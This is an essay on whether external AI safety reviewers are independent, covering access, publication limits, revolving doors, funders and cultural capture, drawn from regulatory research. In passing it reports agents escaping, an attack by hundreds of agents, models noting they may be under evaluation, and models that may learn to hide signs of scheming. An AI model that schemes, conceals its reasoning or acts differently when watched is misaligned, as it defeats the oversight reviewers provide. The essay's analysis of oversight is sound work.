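In October 2000 a federal rule, Regulation Fair Disclosure, prohibited companies from giving important information only to selected analysts. The gap in accuracy appears before the rule but not after it. If hard work had explained the gap, it would have continued, so the timing supports the explanation that managers had favored certain analysts. But the study covers less than two years under the rule, against seven before it, and that shorter period included a stock-market crash, so a smaller gap could have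 persisted undetected.

The study also covers only what managers did, so it doesn't show whether analysts gave in. Matsumoto reasoned that analysts who expect to lose information after a negative report will be less inclined to write one. This is likely, but measuring it would take a different study.

Access stayed valuable after the rule. Green and colleagues studied conferences where brokers introduce investors to a company's managers. When an analyst changed a recommendation on a company, its share price moved more if the analyst's broker had hosted the company at such a conference, especially in the days after the conference. Those brokers' earnings forecasts were also more accurate. Companies therefore still have something valuable they could withhold from their critics, though the study does not show that they do so.

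Companies can also favor friendly analysts in public. *Playing Favorites*, by Cohen, Lou and Malloy, examines earnings calls and finds that companies that disproportionately called on optimistic analysts tended to do worse afterwards. This suggests that some of them were avoiding questions about bad news.

AI reviewers depend on access even more than analysts do, because they cannot test an unreleased model unless its developer lets them. Analysts shunned by a listed company's managers can still read the accounts it must publish. But many AI reviewers took up the work because they worry about AI, so they may be harder to intimidate. Nobody could repeat Chen and Matsumoto's test on AI reviewers today, because there are too few reviews and nothing like an earnings report to show which reviewers were right.

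A developer's choices about access can also change the overall verdict without changing what any reviewer thinks or writes. Suppose half of a developer's reviewers are strict and half are lenient. At each new release, the developer invites back all the lenient ones but only four-fifths of the strict ones, and fills the gaps with newcomers, half of whom are strict. After five releases, only about 30% of the reviewers are strict.

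*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) makes a similar point about institutions, arguing that independence depends on the whole arrangement and not only on the evaluators. It recommends written access terms that last several years and cover renewal. One of its examples, Kenya's part in a joint international test of AI agents, shows that even a government can depend on others for access. Kenya got its access through the exercise itself, and the public record does not show how long that access lasted or whether Kenya could renew it.

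Regulation Fair Disclosure reduced managers' discretion over who received company information. AI developers cannot publish everything they show a reviewer, but they could offer the same access to every reviewer who meets a published standard. Instead, Anthropic currently sorts its reviewers into tiers, and OpenAI has agreed on different terms with each of its four embedded reviewers.

### Days instead of weeks

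SecureBio's disclosure about OpenAI's Astra model followed AEF-1, a standard that members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of reviewers, developed together. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) quote one of its conditions, "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", and observe that the standard does not say when each kind of access is necessary.

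SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, has published an account of how it applies the standard. It asks for a model in nearly the form that customers will get, and for another version without safety training, to measure what the model could do if someone got past the safeguards. It chooses its own methods and controls its public reports. It discloses any funding for the review, the versions it saw and how long it had them, and it warns readers if it thinks the access was insufficient. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information before publication, but not unfavorable results.

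Because of these rules, the public knows that SecureBio had four business days for the Astra review instead of the 20 that are often necessary. But AEF-1 gives a reviewer no way to make a developer wait. SecureBio could have refused to do the review, but that would have left the public with even less information.

Anthropic has set similar deadlines. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, evaluators can design tests for a particular model, and fix and rerun tests that break. A hurried reviewer can still ask the model a standard set of questions, so a short deadline probably eliminates new tests first.

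Short deadlines can work against the developer. Charnock and colleagues argue that lack of time can also cause false alarms, because the reviewer cannot repeat the test to check an odd result. This is one reason to think that most short deadlines come from haste to release a product rather than a wish to hide something, though the public gets an unreliable review in either case.

The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack also began with too little time. OpenAI first gave the reviewers two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains that the reviewers used the extra visits to clarify questions and address limitations in earlier versions of their report. They also asked for a fuller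 set of transcripts.

The reviewers could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often unreliable. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the visits, but the reviewers could not have required it to, and six days was still short for three people investigating an attack by hundreds of agents.

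SecureBio published an awkward result about another model despite its dependence on OpenAI. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biological requests, whereas the best models refuse over 90%. In the same report, SecureBio thanks OpenAI for the opportunity to test the model and looks forward to more work with developers. However, SecureBio ran this test after OpenAI had released the model to a limited group, so the result could no longer delay that first release.

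A reviewer can also decline to give a verdict. *Scheming research*, Apollo Research's list of its assessments, records that in February 2026 Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Whatever Apollo's reason for declining, disclosing it was useful because readers might otherwise have assumed that a model Apollo had examined had passed.

### What OpenAI's reviewers may see, and whom they may ask

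OpenAI's November agreements fall short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised, but they go well beyond letting outsiders query a finished model. According to ITPro, reviewers may get source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documents and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), and may talk to some of the people responsible for the work.

Apollo's assignment is the clearest. thezvi quotes the four claims it will assess:

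1. Training did not reward the model for subversion, meaning covert work against its developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not bring such behavior out.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI was using them internally.
4. If a model did attempt it, the reasoning behind the attempt would be detectable.

These claims are important, and an outsider with only the finished model could not properly check the first or the third. But OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, and it chooses which employees Apollo may talk to. Mother Jones found that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the review teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, so the magazine is not neutral, but Apollo itself disclosed the limits on what it can see and whom it can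 ask in its announcement.

METR's first review covers a single training run, OpenAI's largest use to date of reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards). METR can set its own priorities within that run. In October, it had proposed a much broader survey of misaligned behavior and said reviewers should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower. It has agreed only provisionally to a second METR review, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

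Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests, with access to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. The two organisations plan a second review of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would also cover how test results affect release decisions. Goodfire says it will have "deep access" to OpenAI's models and systems, a phrase that Mother Jones criticizes as vague.

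OpenAI's reviewers mostly cannot talk to the company's employees the way colleagues generally can. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, thinks only two of the four organisations are allowed to talk to employees at all, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that reviewers can ask to speak to people not on the list.

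Conversations with employees matter because documents often leave out what everybody in the office knows. Suppose a company's records state that a monitoring system covers all its AI agents, but an engineer remembers that one team switched it off for a month to save money. A reviewer could study the records carefully and never learn this. The engineer might mention it over lunch, but probably not after being put on the company's list of approved employees, or if the company had to approve the conversation. Such a list excludes some employees and may make the others more careful.

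Open access to staff has drawbacks too. Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on embedded assessments, point out that internal messages mix safety matters with personal information and business strategy. They also warn that employees may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions elsewhere once reviewers can read their messages. These concerns are a decent argument against letting reviewers read every message, but a weaker one against letting them question any engineer who works on the systems under review.

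OpenAI also says that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that reviewers are getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI is right that no settled standard exists, but it could have given broader access without one. Anthropic had already done so for METR, and NPR describes Accenture's access at Anthropic as employee-like.

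The biggest gap is that, as thezvi observes, none of the reviews checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the main job Amodei had in mind for embedded reviewers. All four could therefore do excellent, honest work and leave this unchecked. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI wrote that outside assessments help protect against blind spots, but outsiders are less likely to find one if OpenAI decides in advance where they may look.

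### What the public gets to read

OpenAI has long controlled what reviewers may publish about unreleased models. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, the company said evaluators could publish freely about a model already on the market, but those who tested a model before release were bound by confidentiality agreements or needed approval to publish. OpenAI had the final say over what its system cards included.

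This was still OpenAI's practice in June 2026, when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) opened its findings with a notice that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. A legal team might reasonably check for trade secrets, but it is harder to see why communications staff, whose job is to protect the company's image, should have had to approve an independent evaluation.

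A pilot that summer combined deep access with strict limits on publication. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine its AI monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had escorts on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. They saw internal code and documents and could speak to some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the two groups had agreed to give the public only a broad summary, which they released on October 22. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it, and the groups could not independently disclose the redactions.

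Hidden redactions do more damage than visible ones. Suppose reviewers write ten reports, three of which contain a serious finding, and the developer removes the finding from one of those three. If the reviewers may not mention redactions, the public sees eight reports that look clean and cannot tell which one is misleading. If the reviewers may mention them, the public sees seven clean reports, two with serious findings, and one with a visible redaction that people can ask about.

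Apollo's terms in November were much better. It will publish two reports that set out its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

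Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule is reasonable because an employee may be mistaken or repeating gossip, but it also lets OpenAI keep an employee's account out of the report if Apollo has no other evidence for it. Apollo may still say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

Transluce is not allowed to share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is serious because most of the agents that escaped in July ran on an unreleased model. A report on released models alone could be accurate and still leave out the systems that have caused the most alarm.

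Reviewers seem to face a trade-off between seeing more and publishing more. In the pilot, they saw a lot but could publish only a summary. Apollo can publish a good deal more, but OpenAI decides whom Apollo can talk to. Some trade-off makes sense, because limits on what reviewers can disclose make it safer to show them more. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving reviewers both the access of a comparable employee and full editorial control, with narrow rights of redaction for the developer. METR's October agreement with Anthropic comes fairly close to this.

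Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication as long as the public learned that a review had taken place. This might persuade reluctant companies to take part. But companies would use the clause mostly when the findings were bad, and the public might be reassured just by knowing there had been a review. Charnock and colleagues favor guarantees that developers cannot block publication, which seems right for any review a government relies on.

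### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

A developer can also influence reviews through its own employees. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who, according to thezvi, had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical point of contact for the outside investigators. thezvi writes that the ostensible reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration.

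All three have since criticized OpenAI's agreements with its reviewers. Korbak called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni wrote that, in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements to their access. He had asked colleagues why the auditors were negotiating when Altman had already promised much more, and nobody had a good answer.

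The three dismissed employees knew the arrangements from the inside, and the published terms support much of what they say about access, though they may be bitter about their former employer. The company may have dismissed them for a real breach of confidentiality, which would be legitimate, or for helping an investigator, which would be a grave abuse. Outsiders would need to know what the three shared, with whom and under what rules to tell which happened.

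The dismissals could discourage other employees even if OpenAI had good cause. An engineer who hears that colleagues lost their jobs over contact with reviewers may answer only the exact question asked. Clear written rules about what employees may tell reviewers would help, as would a promise not to punish anyone who follows them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that agreements protect reviewers from legal action for work within the agreed scope and preserve any whistleblowing rights. Employees who talk to reviewers in good faith need protection at least as much.

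### Trade secrets and the case for deeper access

Developers have real secrets to protect. A training method may be worth billions of dollars, and a reviewer who works with several companies could accidentally carry it from one to another. The Straits Times reports that AI companies fear embedded reviewers will take information to rivals. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, accordingly supports outside assessments "where appropriate" and wants them to be secure and fit for purpose.

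Even modest technical access can reveal information about a model. When a language model chooses its next word, it assigns a probability to each candidate. In their paper on dangerous capabilities, Charnock and colleagues note that a reviewer who sees these probabilities may be able to work out details of the model's size and design. A version without safety training could also help a malicious reviewer plan a cyberattack.

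Legal risk is another reason for caution. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a forensic report by its security consultant. A court could likewise order an AI developer to give a frank review to people who are suing it. While reviews are voluntary, a company that invites scrutiny takes on a risk that a secretive rival avoids. This is a better reason to make reviews compulsory, so that rivals face the same risk, than to keep them shallow.

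Other industries already give inspectors access. In their work on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues describe how the European Central Bank's inspectors work in lockable offices at the banks they inspect and can read relevant systems but not change them. American nuclear plants each have at least two resident inspectors. Certain senior bank examiners in the United States must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. An AI developer could require a similar delay before a reviewer joins a competitor, which would partly address the worry about rivals. The developer's own employees can sometimes move directly to a competitor.

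These precedents from banks and nuclear plants show that inspectors can see trade secrets without ruining a company. But those inspectors have legal authority, so the precedents don't show that companies would volunteer for inspection.

Deeper access also improves testing. Researchers distinguish three levels. With black-box access, a reviewer can only ask the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to words. White-box access lets the reviewer retrain the model and examine all of its internal activity.

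Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 10,000 attempts. A black-box reviewer who asks the question 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing that answer, but it will come up regularly once millions of people are using the model. A reviewer who can see the probabilities the model assigns to each word could calculate how likely it is to produce that exact answer, without waiting for it to appear.

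Reviewers with access to checkpoints can find problems that are hidden in the finished model. Charnock and colleagues report that during one phase of training for OpenAI's o3 model, the share of cases in which the model wrote that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to more than 20%. A checkpoint may also show signs of scheming that the model later learns to hide or phrase innocently. Sharing checkpoints also places a fairly small burden on developers, because reviewers can test them while training continues.

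How deep a review should go depends on what is at stake. In their paper on dangerous capabilities, Charnock and colleagues propose three levels that combine access to the model, information about it and time. The lowest, with black-box access and minimal information, might be enough for a minor update. The highest, with white-box access and comprehensive information, would suit a model whose abilities have increased sharply or whose release depends on the result. If each report stated its level, readers could see when a developer had released a much more powerful model after only the lowest level of review.

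## Do shared careers, funders and friendships bias reviewers?

A reviewer with neutral funding and full access might still go easy on a developer because they hope to work there one day, rely on a donor who has money in the company, or have come to see AI much as the company's staff do. Sacks did not distinguish these reasons when he called METR "intertwined" with Anthropic's investors and staff, but a rule that addresses one may do nothing about the others. Economists have studied the influence of job prospects closely, whereas most claims about donors and friendships rest on inference.

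### Hope of a future job

Officials who hope to join the industry they oversee might be lenient to please a future employer, or they might be tough to show the skill that employers want. Large American studies have found evidence for both.

The best evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, where many of the examiners who decide whether to grant patents soon leave for the law firms that file applications for inventors. A new patent attorney can earn up to $160,000, against roughly $75,000 to $104,000 for an examiner with two years' experience. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked about a million decisions from 2001 to 2015 to the examiners who made them and the firms that later hired those examiners. Departing examiners' grant rates were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for applications filed by their future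 employers than for those filed by other firms.

Tabakovic and Wollmann could largely rule out two other explanations, that those firms filed better applications or that the examiners were generous to everyone, because they compared each examiner's decisions across firms and each firm's results across examiners. The office also assigns applications more or less at random within small specialist units. Other inventors later cited the patents granted to future employers 21% to 27% less often, which suggests that the examiners had lowered their standards.

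Examiners were also lenient toward firms that might have hired them but did not. Other firms in the same postal district as the eventual employer had a grant rate about five percentage points higher. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. This is good evidence of bias, but it doesn't establish secret deals because, as Tabakovic and Wollmann point out, a tacit understanding or a social norm would produce the same pattern.

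Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, seem to behave differently. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases over false financial reporting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. The researchers measured how tough enforcement was by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

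SEC lawyers who later joined law firms were much like their colleagues, except that they won larger damages in cases where there were any. Those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC had been noticeably tougher. Moving from the middle of the range to the 75th percentile in how often the future employer did such work was associated with 28% higher damages, and with criminal proceedings and a charge against the chief executive each being about 7% more likely.

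This supports the view that employers reward skill, with some exceptions. Among lawyers bound for these specialist firms, some outcomes were weaker for those who worked near the SEC's senior officials in Washington or were joining a firm with many former SEC staff. Contacts may matter more than toughness in those jobs.

The study also covers only civil cases the SEC filed, but a lawyer who wanted to do someone a favor might do it earlier, by not bringing a case. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), made a similar objection in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. POGO had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before investigations reached litigation. deHaan and colleagues looked for indirect signs of such favors by comparing cases with more and less press coverage, and found none.

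*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses about 34,000 online CVs of current and former bank regulators. Slightly more regulators left for the private sector at times and in states where their agency was enforcing the rules strictly. If regulators commonly traded leniency for jobs, fewer should have left under those conditions. Lucca and colleagues suggest that strict or complicated rules may be good for regulators' careers, because banks will pay for people who understand the rules.

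They call this test "admittedly naïve", and it is the least direct of the three. They knew how many regulators left and how many severe orders each agency issued, but not whether any particular regulator had gone easy on a future employer, which the patent study could check. The banking results are evidence against regulators widely trading leniency for jobs, but they raise a different worry that overseers may favor complexity because they profit from it. AI reviewers could likewise come to favor elaborate audits that only people like themselves can perform.

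I think the results differ mainly because the jobs do.

An SEC lawyer who wins large damages shows opposing firms the skill their clients need, while a patent examiner who rejects an application annoys the law firm and shows it few skills it would pay for. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) makes the related argument that limits on former regulators should depend on which agency they left and what they do next.

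An AI developer hiring safety staff wants people who can find faults, so a reviewer who uncovers a subtle flaw may well get a job offer. The developer may be less keen to hire a reviewer who publicized the flaw a week before a launch. The hope of a job could therefore encourage reviewers to search hard but report quietly. They may also have a stronger incentive to be lenient than SEC staff do, because their likely employer is the company under review, not a law firm that defends such companies.

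Credit-rating analysts are perhaps a closer comparison, since they are also private reviewers. According to Tabakovic and Wollmann, two studies found that analysts gave slightly higher ratings to companies they later joined, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. One of the studies also found that these analysts were more accurate overall. A rule that drove them out of the job would reduce bias but might make ratings less accurate.

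No comparable study checks AI reviewers' findings against their later jobs, but reviewers do face the temptation of industry jobs. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that few people have the mix of technical and governance knowledge that AI auditing needs, and that the companies they would audit often lure them away with lucrative offers.

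### Donors with ties to the industry

METR takes no money from AI companies or from frontier companies' employees, so any financial influence would have to come from other donors. Its listed supporters include the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED; the Pew Charitable Trusts; the Packard Foundation; Schmidt Sciences; individuals from the trading firm Jane Street; and the AI Security Institute. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office.

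Having many donors protects a reviewer, because it can lose any one of them and keep operating. But METR lists its donors' names without the amounts they gave, so a reader can't tell whether a few of them gave most of the money. The list also credits recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund without naming the people who paid for the grants. Testing Sacks's claim about Anthropic's investors would require knowing who those people were, how much they gave, and how much of Anthropic they owned.

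Even then, the tie would not show bias. A better test, modeled on the patent study, would be whether METR treats a company its donors have invested in more gently than it treats that company's rivals. METR reviews both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a rough comparison is possible. It would be hard to interpret, though, because the two companies give METR different access and may deserve different verdicts.

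The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) accepts some kinds of funding that METR refuses. Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, launched the nonprofit in January 2026 to promote outside audits and develop standards for them. Kahn reports that it had raised $7.5 million, including donations from current and former non-executive employees of frontier companies. Brundage said these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and would love to see more accountability. That may well be true, but some of them may also own shares in the companies that AVERI's standards would affect.

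AVERI does not audit anyone, so it has no findings that a funder could pressure it to soften. It instead influences what counts as a proper audit. Two of its other funders have an interest in how that is defined. Fathom promotes licensed private verifiers, and the AI Underwriting Company is an insurer whose standards auditors could check. If these donors affect AVERI's work, they are more likely to lead it to favor auditing in general than a particular developer.

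Some donors support more than one of these groups. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup investor Y Combinator, has given to both METR and AVERI. Grantmakers also have personal ties. Coefficient Giving, which funds AVERI, requires staff who investigate or recommend grants to disclose certain close relationships. This is sensible because a reviewer that is careful about its own friendships could still depend on a grant officer with close friends at a developer.

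### How cultural capture works

An overseer can also favor an industry with no thought of money or a job. James Kwak, a law professor, tried to explain why American bank regulators had agreed with the banks so often before the 2008 financial crisis. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, describes three ways in which an industry can influence how its overseers think:

- **Identity.** People trust members of their own group more, even if the group is arbitrary. Trainee officers in the Swiss military, for example, were more trusting of their own platoon than of others.
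- **Status.** People defer to those they look up to, even on unrelated matters. In one experiment, players labelled as "stars", supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz, received better offers in a bargaining game.
- **Relationships.** People find it harder to act against somebody they know and will meet again.

Kwak gives an example of identity from 2010, when staff setting up a new consumer-protection bureau visited a large financial institution. An executive mistook an employee of the institution's regulator for one of the visitors and introduced himself. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

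Status mattered because finance was rich, glamorous and increasingly mathematical. A regulator who couldn't follow the mathematics of a new risk model had to choose between an old rule that everyone knew was crude and a theory that famous economists supported. To illustrate the influence of relationships, Kwak quotes a blogger who felt more sympathy for Treasury officials after a friendly meeting there and concluded that he had been "corrupted, a little".

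Kwak does not think these pressures explain everything. Free-market ideas also had serious academic support, and presidents appointed officials who already believed in them. He expects cultural capture to matter most where overseers resemble the industry's staff and mix with them socially, where the industry has high status and an appealing purpose, and where the questions are technical and hard to settle. Frontier AI fits this description fairly well. He also expects an industry to rely more on cultural influence when rules against bribery and similar favors are strict, so METR's refusal of company money does not protect it against this kind of influence.

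### Telling capture from honest agreement

An overseer who agrees with the industry may simply be right. Kwak recalls in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013) that the hard part of his research was separating cultural capture from ordinary ideology. He concludes that in most cases nobody can prove that cultural capture decided the outcome, because a person's belief always has several possible explanations.

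Documents occasionally reveal some of a regulator's reasoning. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, discusses the SEC's investigation of ABACUS, a mortgage deal at the investment bank Goldman Sachs. James Kidney, a veteran SEC lawyer, wanted to pursue senior Goldman executives, but colleagues opposed this. Reid Muoio, who led the team on complex mortgage securities, expressed sympathy in an email for "good people who have done one bad thing". Kwak treats the email as conclusive evidence, but he admits that he cannot judge whether the SEC would have won the broader case. The email therefore shows Muoio's sympathy more clearly than it shows any effect of that sympathy on the case.

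AI reviews would allow more systematic tests. Two equally skilled teams, only one with close friends at the developer, could assess the same transcripts and test results. If the team with friends consistently judged the risks to be lower, greater knowledge could not explain the difference. Kwak doubts that such experiments are practical for regulatory policy, but they seem more practical for AI reviews because much of the evidence is in files that a second team can read.

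Another test is whether reviewers change their minds. Kwak argues that beliefs people adopt from their group or for status tend to be "sticky" because people do not recognize where the beliefs came from. Before a review, reviewers could write down which results would make them call a model dangerous. A reviewer who got those results but discounted them would then need to explain why.

The direction of a reviewer's mistakes can also be evidence of bias, since honest errors should include both overestimates and underestimates of risk. Suppose later events showed that a reviewer had misjudged ten risks and underestimated nine of them. If errors in either direction were equally likely, the chance of nine or more underestimates would be only about 1%. The reviewer might still have an innocent blind spot, so it would help to know whether reviewers without ties to the developer had made the same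 mistakes.

### Friendships and shared offices in AI

NPR reports that METR has disclosed working out of Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts staff from some AI companies. METR has also disclosed close personal relationships, including those of people directly involved in one of its evaluations. These disclosures show that reviewers and developers mix socially, but not that any reviewer softened a finding. They also make METR look worse than a reviewer that has the same ties but doesn't disclose them.

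Past employment is another common tie, as with Brundage and OpenAI. The SEC study is mildly reassuring here, because in a smaller set of 195 observations, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between lawyers who had come from private law firms and the rest. But most of those lawyers had not worked for the companies they were prosecuting, whereas a former OpenAI researcher who reviews OpenAI may be judging friends and old projects.

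It is unclear which way cultural influence would push AI reviewers. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with staff at the Environmental Protection Agency, who often take the job because they care about the environment. Many AI reviewers similarly took up the work because they worry about AI, and they may identify with others who share that worry, including both company employees and the companies' critics. People in this group might overestimate the danger of AI and also be too ready to trust a company whose staff share their fears, so the market critics and the safety critics could both be partly right.

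Kwak suggests recruiting overseers from more varied backgrounds and appointing an official devil's advocate. Brundage has proposed building audit teams from accounting firms, cybersecurity testers, AI safety nonprofits and universities. His aim is to get the right skills, but such a team would also be less likely to share one outlook.

However, dissent does not help if nobody listens to it. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan warned at the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that changes in finance were making the system less stable. Senior figures criticized him strongly, and the Federal Reserve did not change its policy. A devil's advocate on an AI review would probably need the right to publish a dissent, or at least to have it answered in the main report.

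### The conflict policies of METR and Apollo

Unlike METR, Apollo Research generally charges for its evaluations, but it will not accept payment that depends on the result. It takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and it refuses work that would misrepresent its research.

Apollo bars anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from taking part in its evaluation. METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose the rest in its reports. NPR reports that METR's recently adopted policy balances "required skills and potential bias". Apollo's rule is easier to apply, because a person either owns shares in a developer or doesn't. METR's approach leaves more to judgement, and an organisation that badly needs an expert may be too lenient about that expert's conflicts.

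Rules about friendships have to leave some room for judgement, though, because the field is so small that a ban on reviewing any company where one has a friend might leave nobody to do the work. None of Apollo's four published rules mentions friends or partners, although Apollo says they are only part of its internal policy.

Disclosures would be more useful if they were more specific. A statement that "some staff" have close relationships with a company could refer to one junior programmer on a team of 20 or to the person who wrote the conclusions. Reviewers could report how many team members had such ties, and whether any of them had the final say, while still protecting people's privacy.

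### Rules on shares and cooling-off periods

Shares are the easiest tie to regulate because people can usually count and sell them. Suppose a reviewer owns $400,000 of a developer's shares, and a harsh report would lower their price by 5%. Publishing the report would cost the reviewer $20,000. If the reviewer instead held the same amount in a broad fund with 2% of its money in the developer, the direct loss would be only $400. A sensible rule could therefore ban direct holdings and allow broad funds.

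The rule should also cover a partner's shares, since a loss usually affects both people. Former employees are harder to deal with, because they may own private-company shares that they can't easily sell. They could stay out of reviews of that company until they have sold their shares.

Cooling-off periods, which delay a move from overseer to industry, are more controversial. The ban on job talks in California's AB 1405 ends with the audit, so an auditor hoping for a job offer the next month still has a reason to be lenient. Former senior SEC officials, like some bank examiners, face a one-year wait, but the SEC's rule has a large gap. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* explains that Robert Khuzami, the SEC's enforcement director during the Goldman case, could not personally appear before the agency for his new firm's clients during that year. He could still advise the firm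 behind the scenes.

Overseers seem to care about their future job options. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, examined payroll data on 22 million federal employees, who face restrictions on later jobs once their base salary passes a certain threshold. Salaries bunch just below it, which suggests that some employees give up pay to avoid the restrictions. Drexel LeBow's summary of the research, also titled *Closing the Revolving Door*, reports estimates that removing all such restrictions would make regulators almost 3% more lenient, and that tightening them would reduce the supply of federal workers by only 0.14%.

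That small figure may not hold for AI reviewers, whose pay would rise far more if they left. It could also hide the loss of the best people. Lucca and colleagues found that bank regulators with advanced degrees already stayed about two years less than others, and they warn that tighter rules alone could make it harder to keep talented staff. Tabakovic and Wollmann found evidence of bias but are also cautious, because the prospect of a good job later may attract able people and make them work harder.

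A one-year wait would also leave much of the temptation in place. Suppose a reviewer could earn $400,000 a year more at a developer and would work there for five years. The move would be worth $2 million, or $1.6 million if the reviewer had to wait a year and then worked there for four. If AI reviewers behave like the patent examiners, who favored other likely employers as well as the firm that hired them, a rule that covers only the company under review will still allow some leniency.

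A reasonable compromise would be to apply the waiting period only to people who lead a review or sign its conclusions, and to pay them during it. Junior staff could then still use reviewing as a way into the industry, while those with the most influence over the verdict would have less to gain from pleasing the company. Raising reviewers' salaries would help more directly, by narrowing the pay gap that makes a developer's offer tempting.

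## What happens when there are few developers and few reviewers?

A reviewing firm may be reluctant to criticize a developer that supplies a fifth of its income, even if its staff have no friends there and no hope of a job there. Because there are only about five frontier developers, a firm that earns most of its income by reviewing them is bound to depend that heavily on some of them.

Financial auditors have rules that limit how much they can depend on one client. Under the international code of ethics for accountants, special safeguards apply once a client such as a listed company or a bank has supplied more than 15% of an audit firm's fees for two years in a row. After five years in a row, the firm must normally resign. Britain sets the limit for listed companies at 10%.

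A reviewer with five equal clients earns 20% of its income from each. It would need at least seven equal clients to get each below 15%, and at least 11 to get each below 10%. A reviewer could therefore work for every frontier developer in the world and still exceed both limits. With five developers as equal clients, it would have to earn more than a quarter of its income elsewhere to stay under 15%, and more than half to stay under 10%.

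Losing one client of five also hurts much more than losing one of fifty. Suppose a reviewer earns $10 million a year and spends $9 million, mostly on salaries. If it has fifty equal clients and one leaves, it loses $200,000 and still has $800,000 to spare. If it has five equal clients and one leaves, it loses $2 million and must find another $1 million or dismiss staff. The firm with fifty clients can probably find a replacement, but the firm with five may have no other frontier developer to approach. Koivula and Tlaie warned in 2025 that a small assessor might come to rely too heavily on regular contracts from one company.

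Brundage and colleagues cite Enron as an example of what happens when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients, but Enron's $52 million was well under 1% of Arthur Andersen's worldwide revenue in 2000, which was more than $8 billion. Enron was, however, a very important client for Andersen's Houston office and the partners who worked there, so a 15% limit on the whole firm would have missed the problem. Similarly, Anthropic's fees are a tiny share of Accenture's total revenue but could be a large share of the reviewing team's. A sensible limit would apply to the team as well as the firm.

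The scarcity of reviewers also gives them some power. A developer that falls out with METR cannot easily find a comparable reviewer, especially before the White House's December deadline for hiring auditors. This probably helped METR get good terms from Anthropic. But scarcity does little to help an unknown reviewer, and it will help METR less if developers can satisfy the government by hiring a large consulting firm instead.

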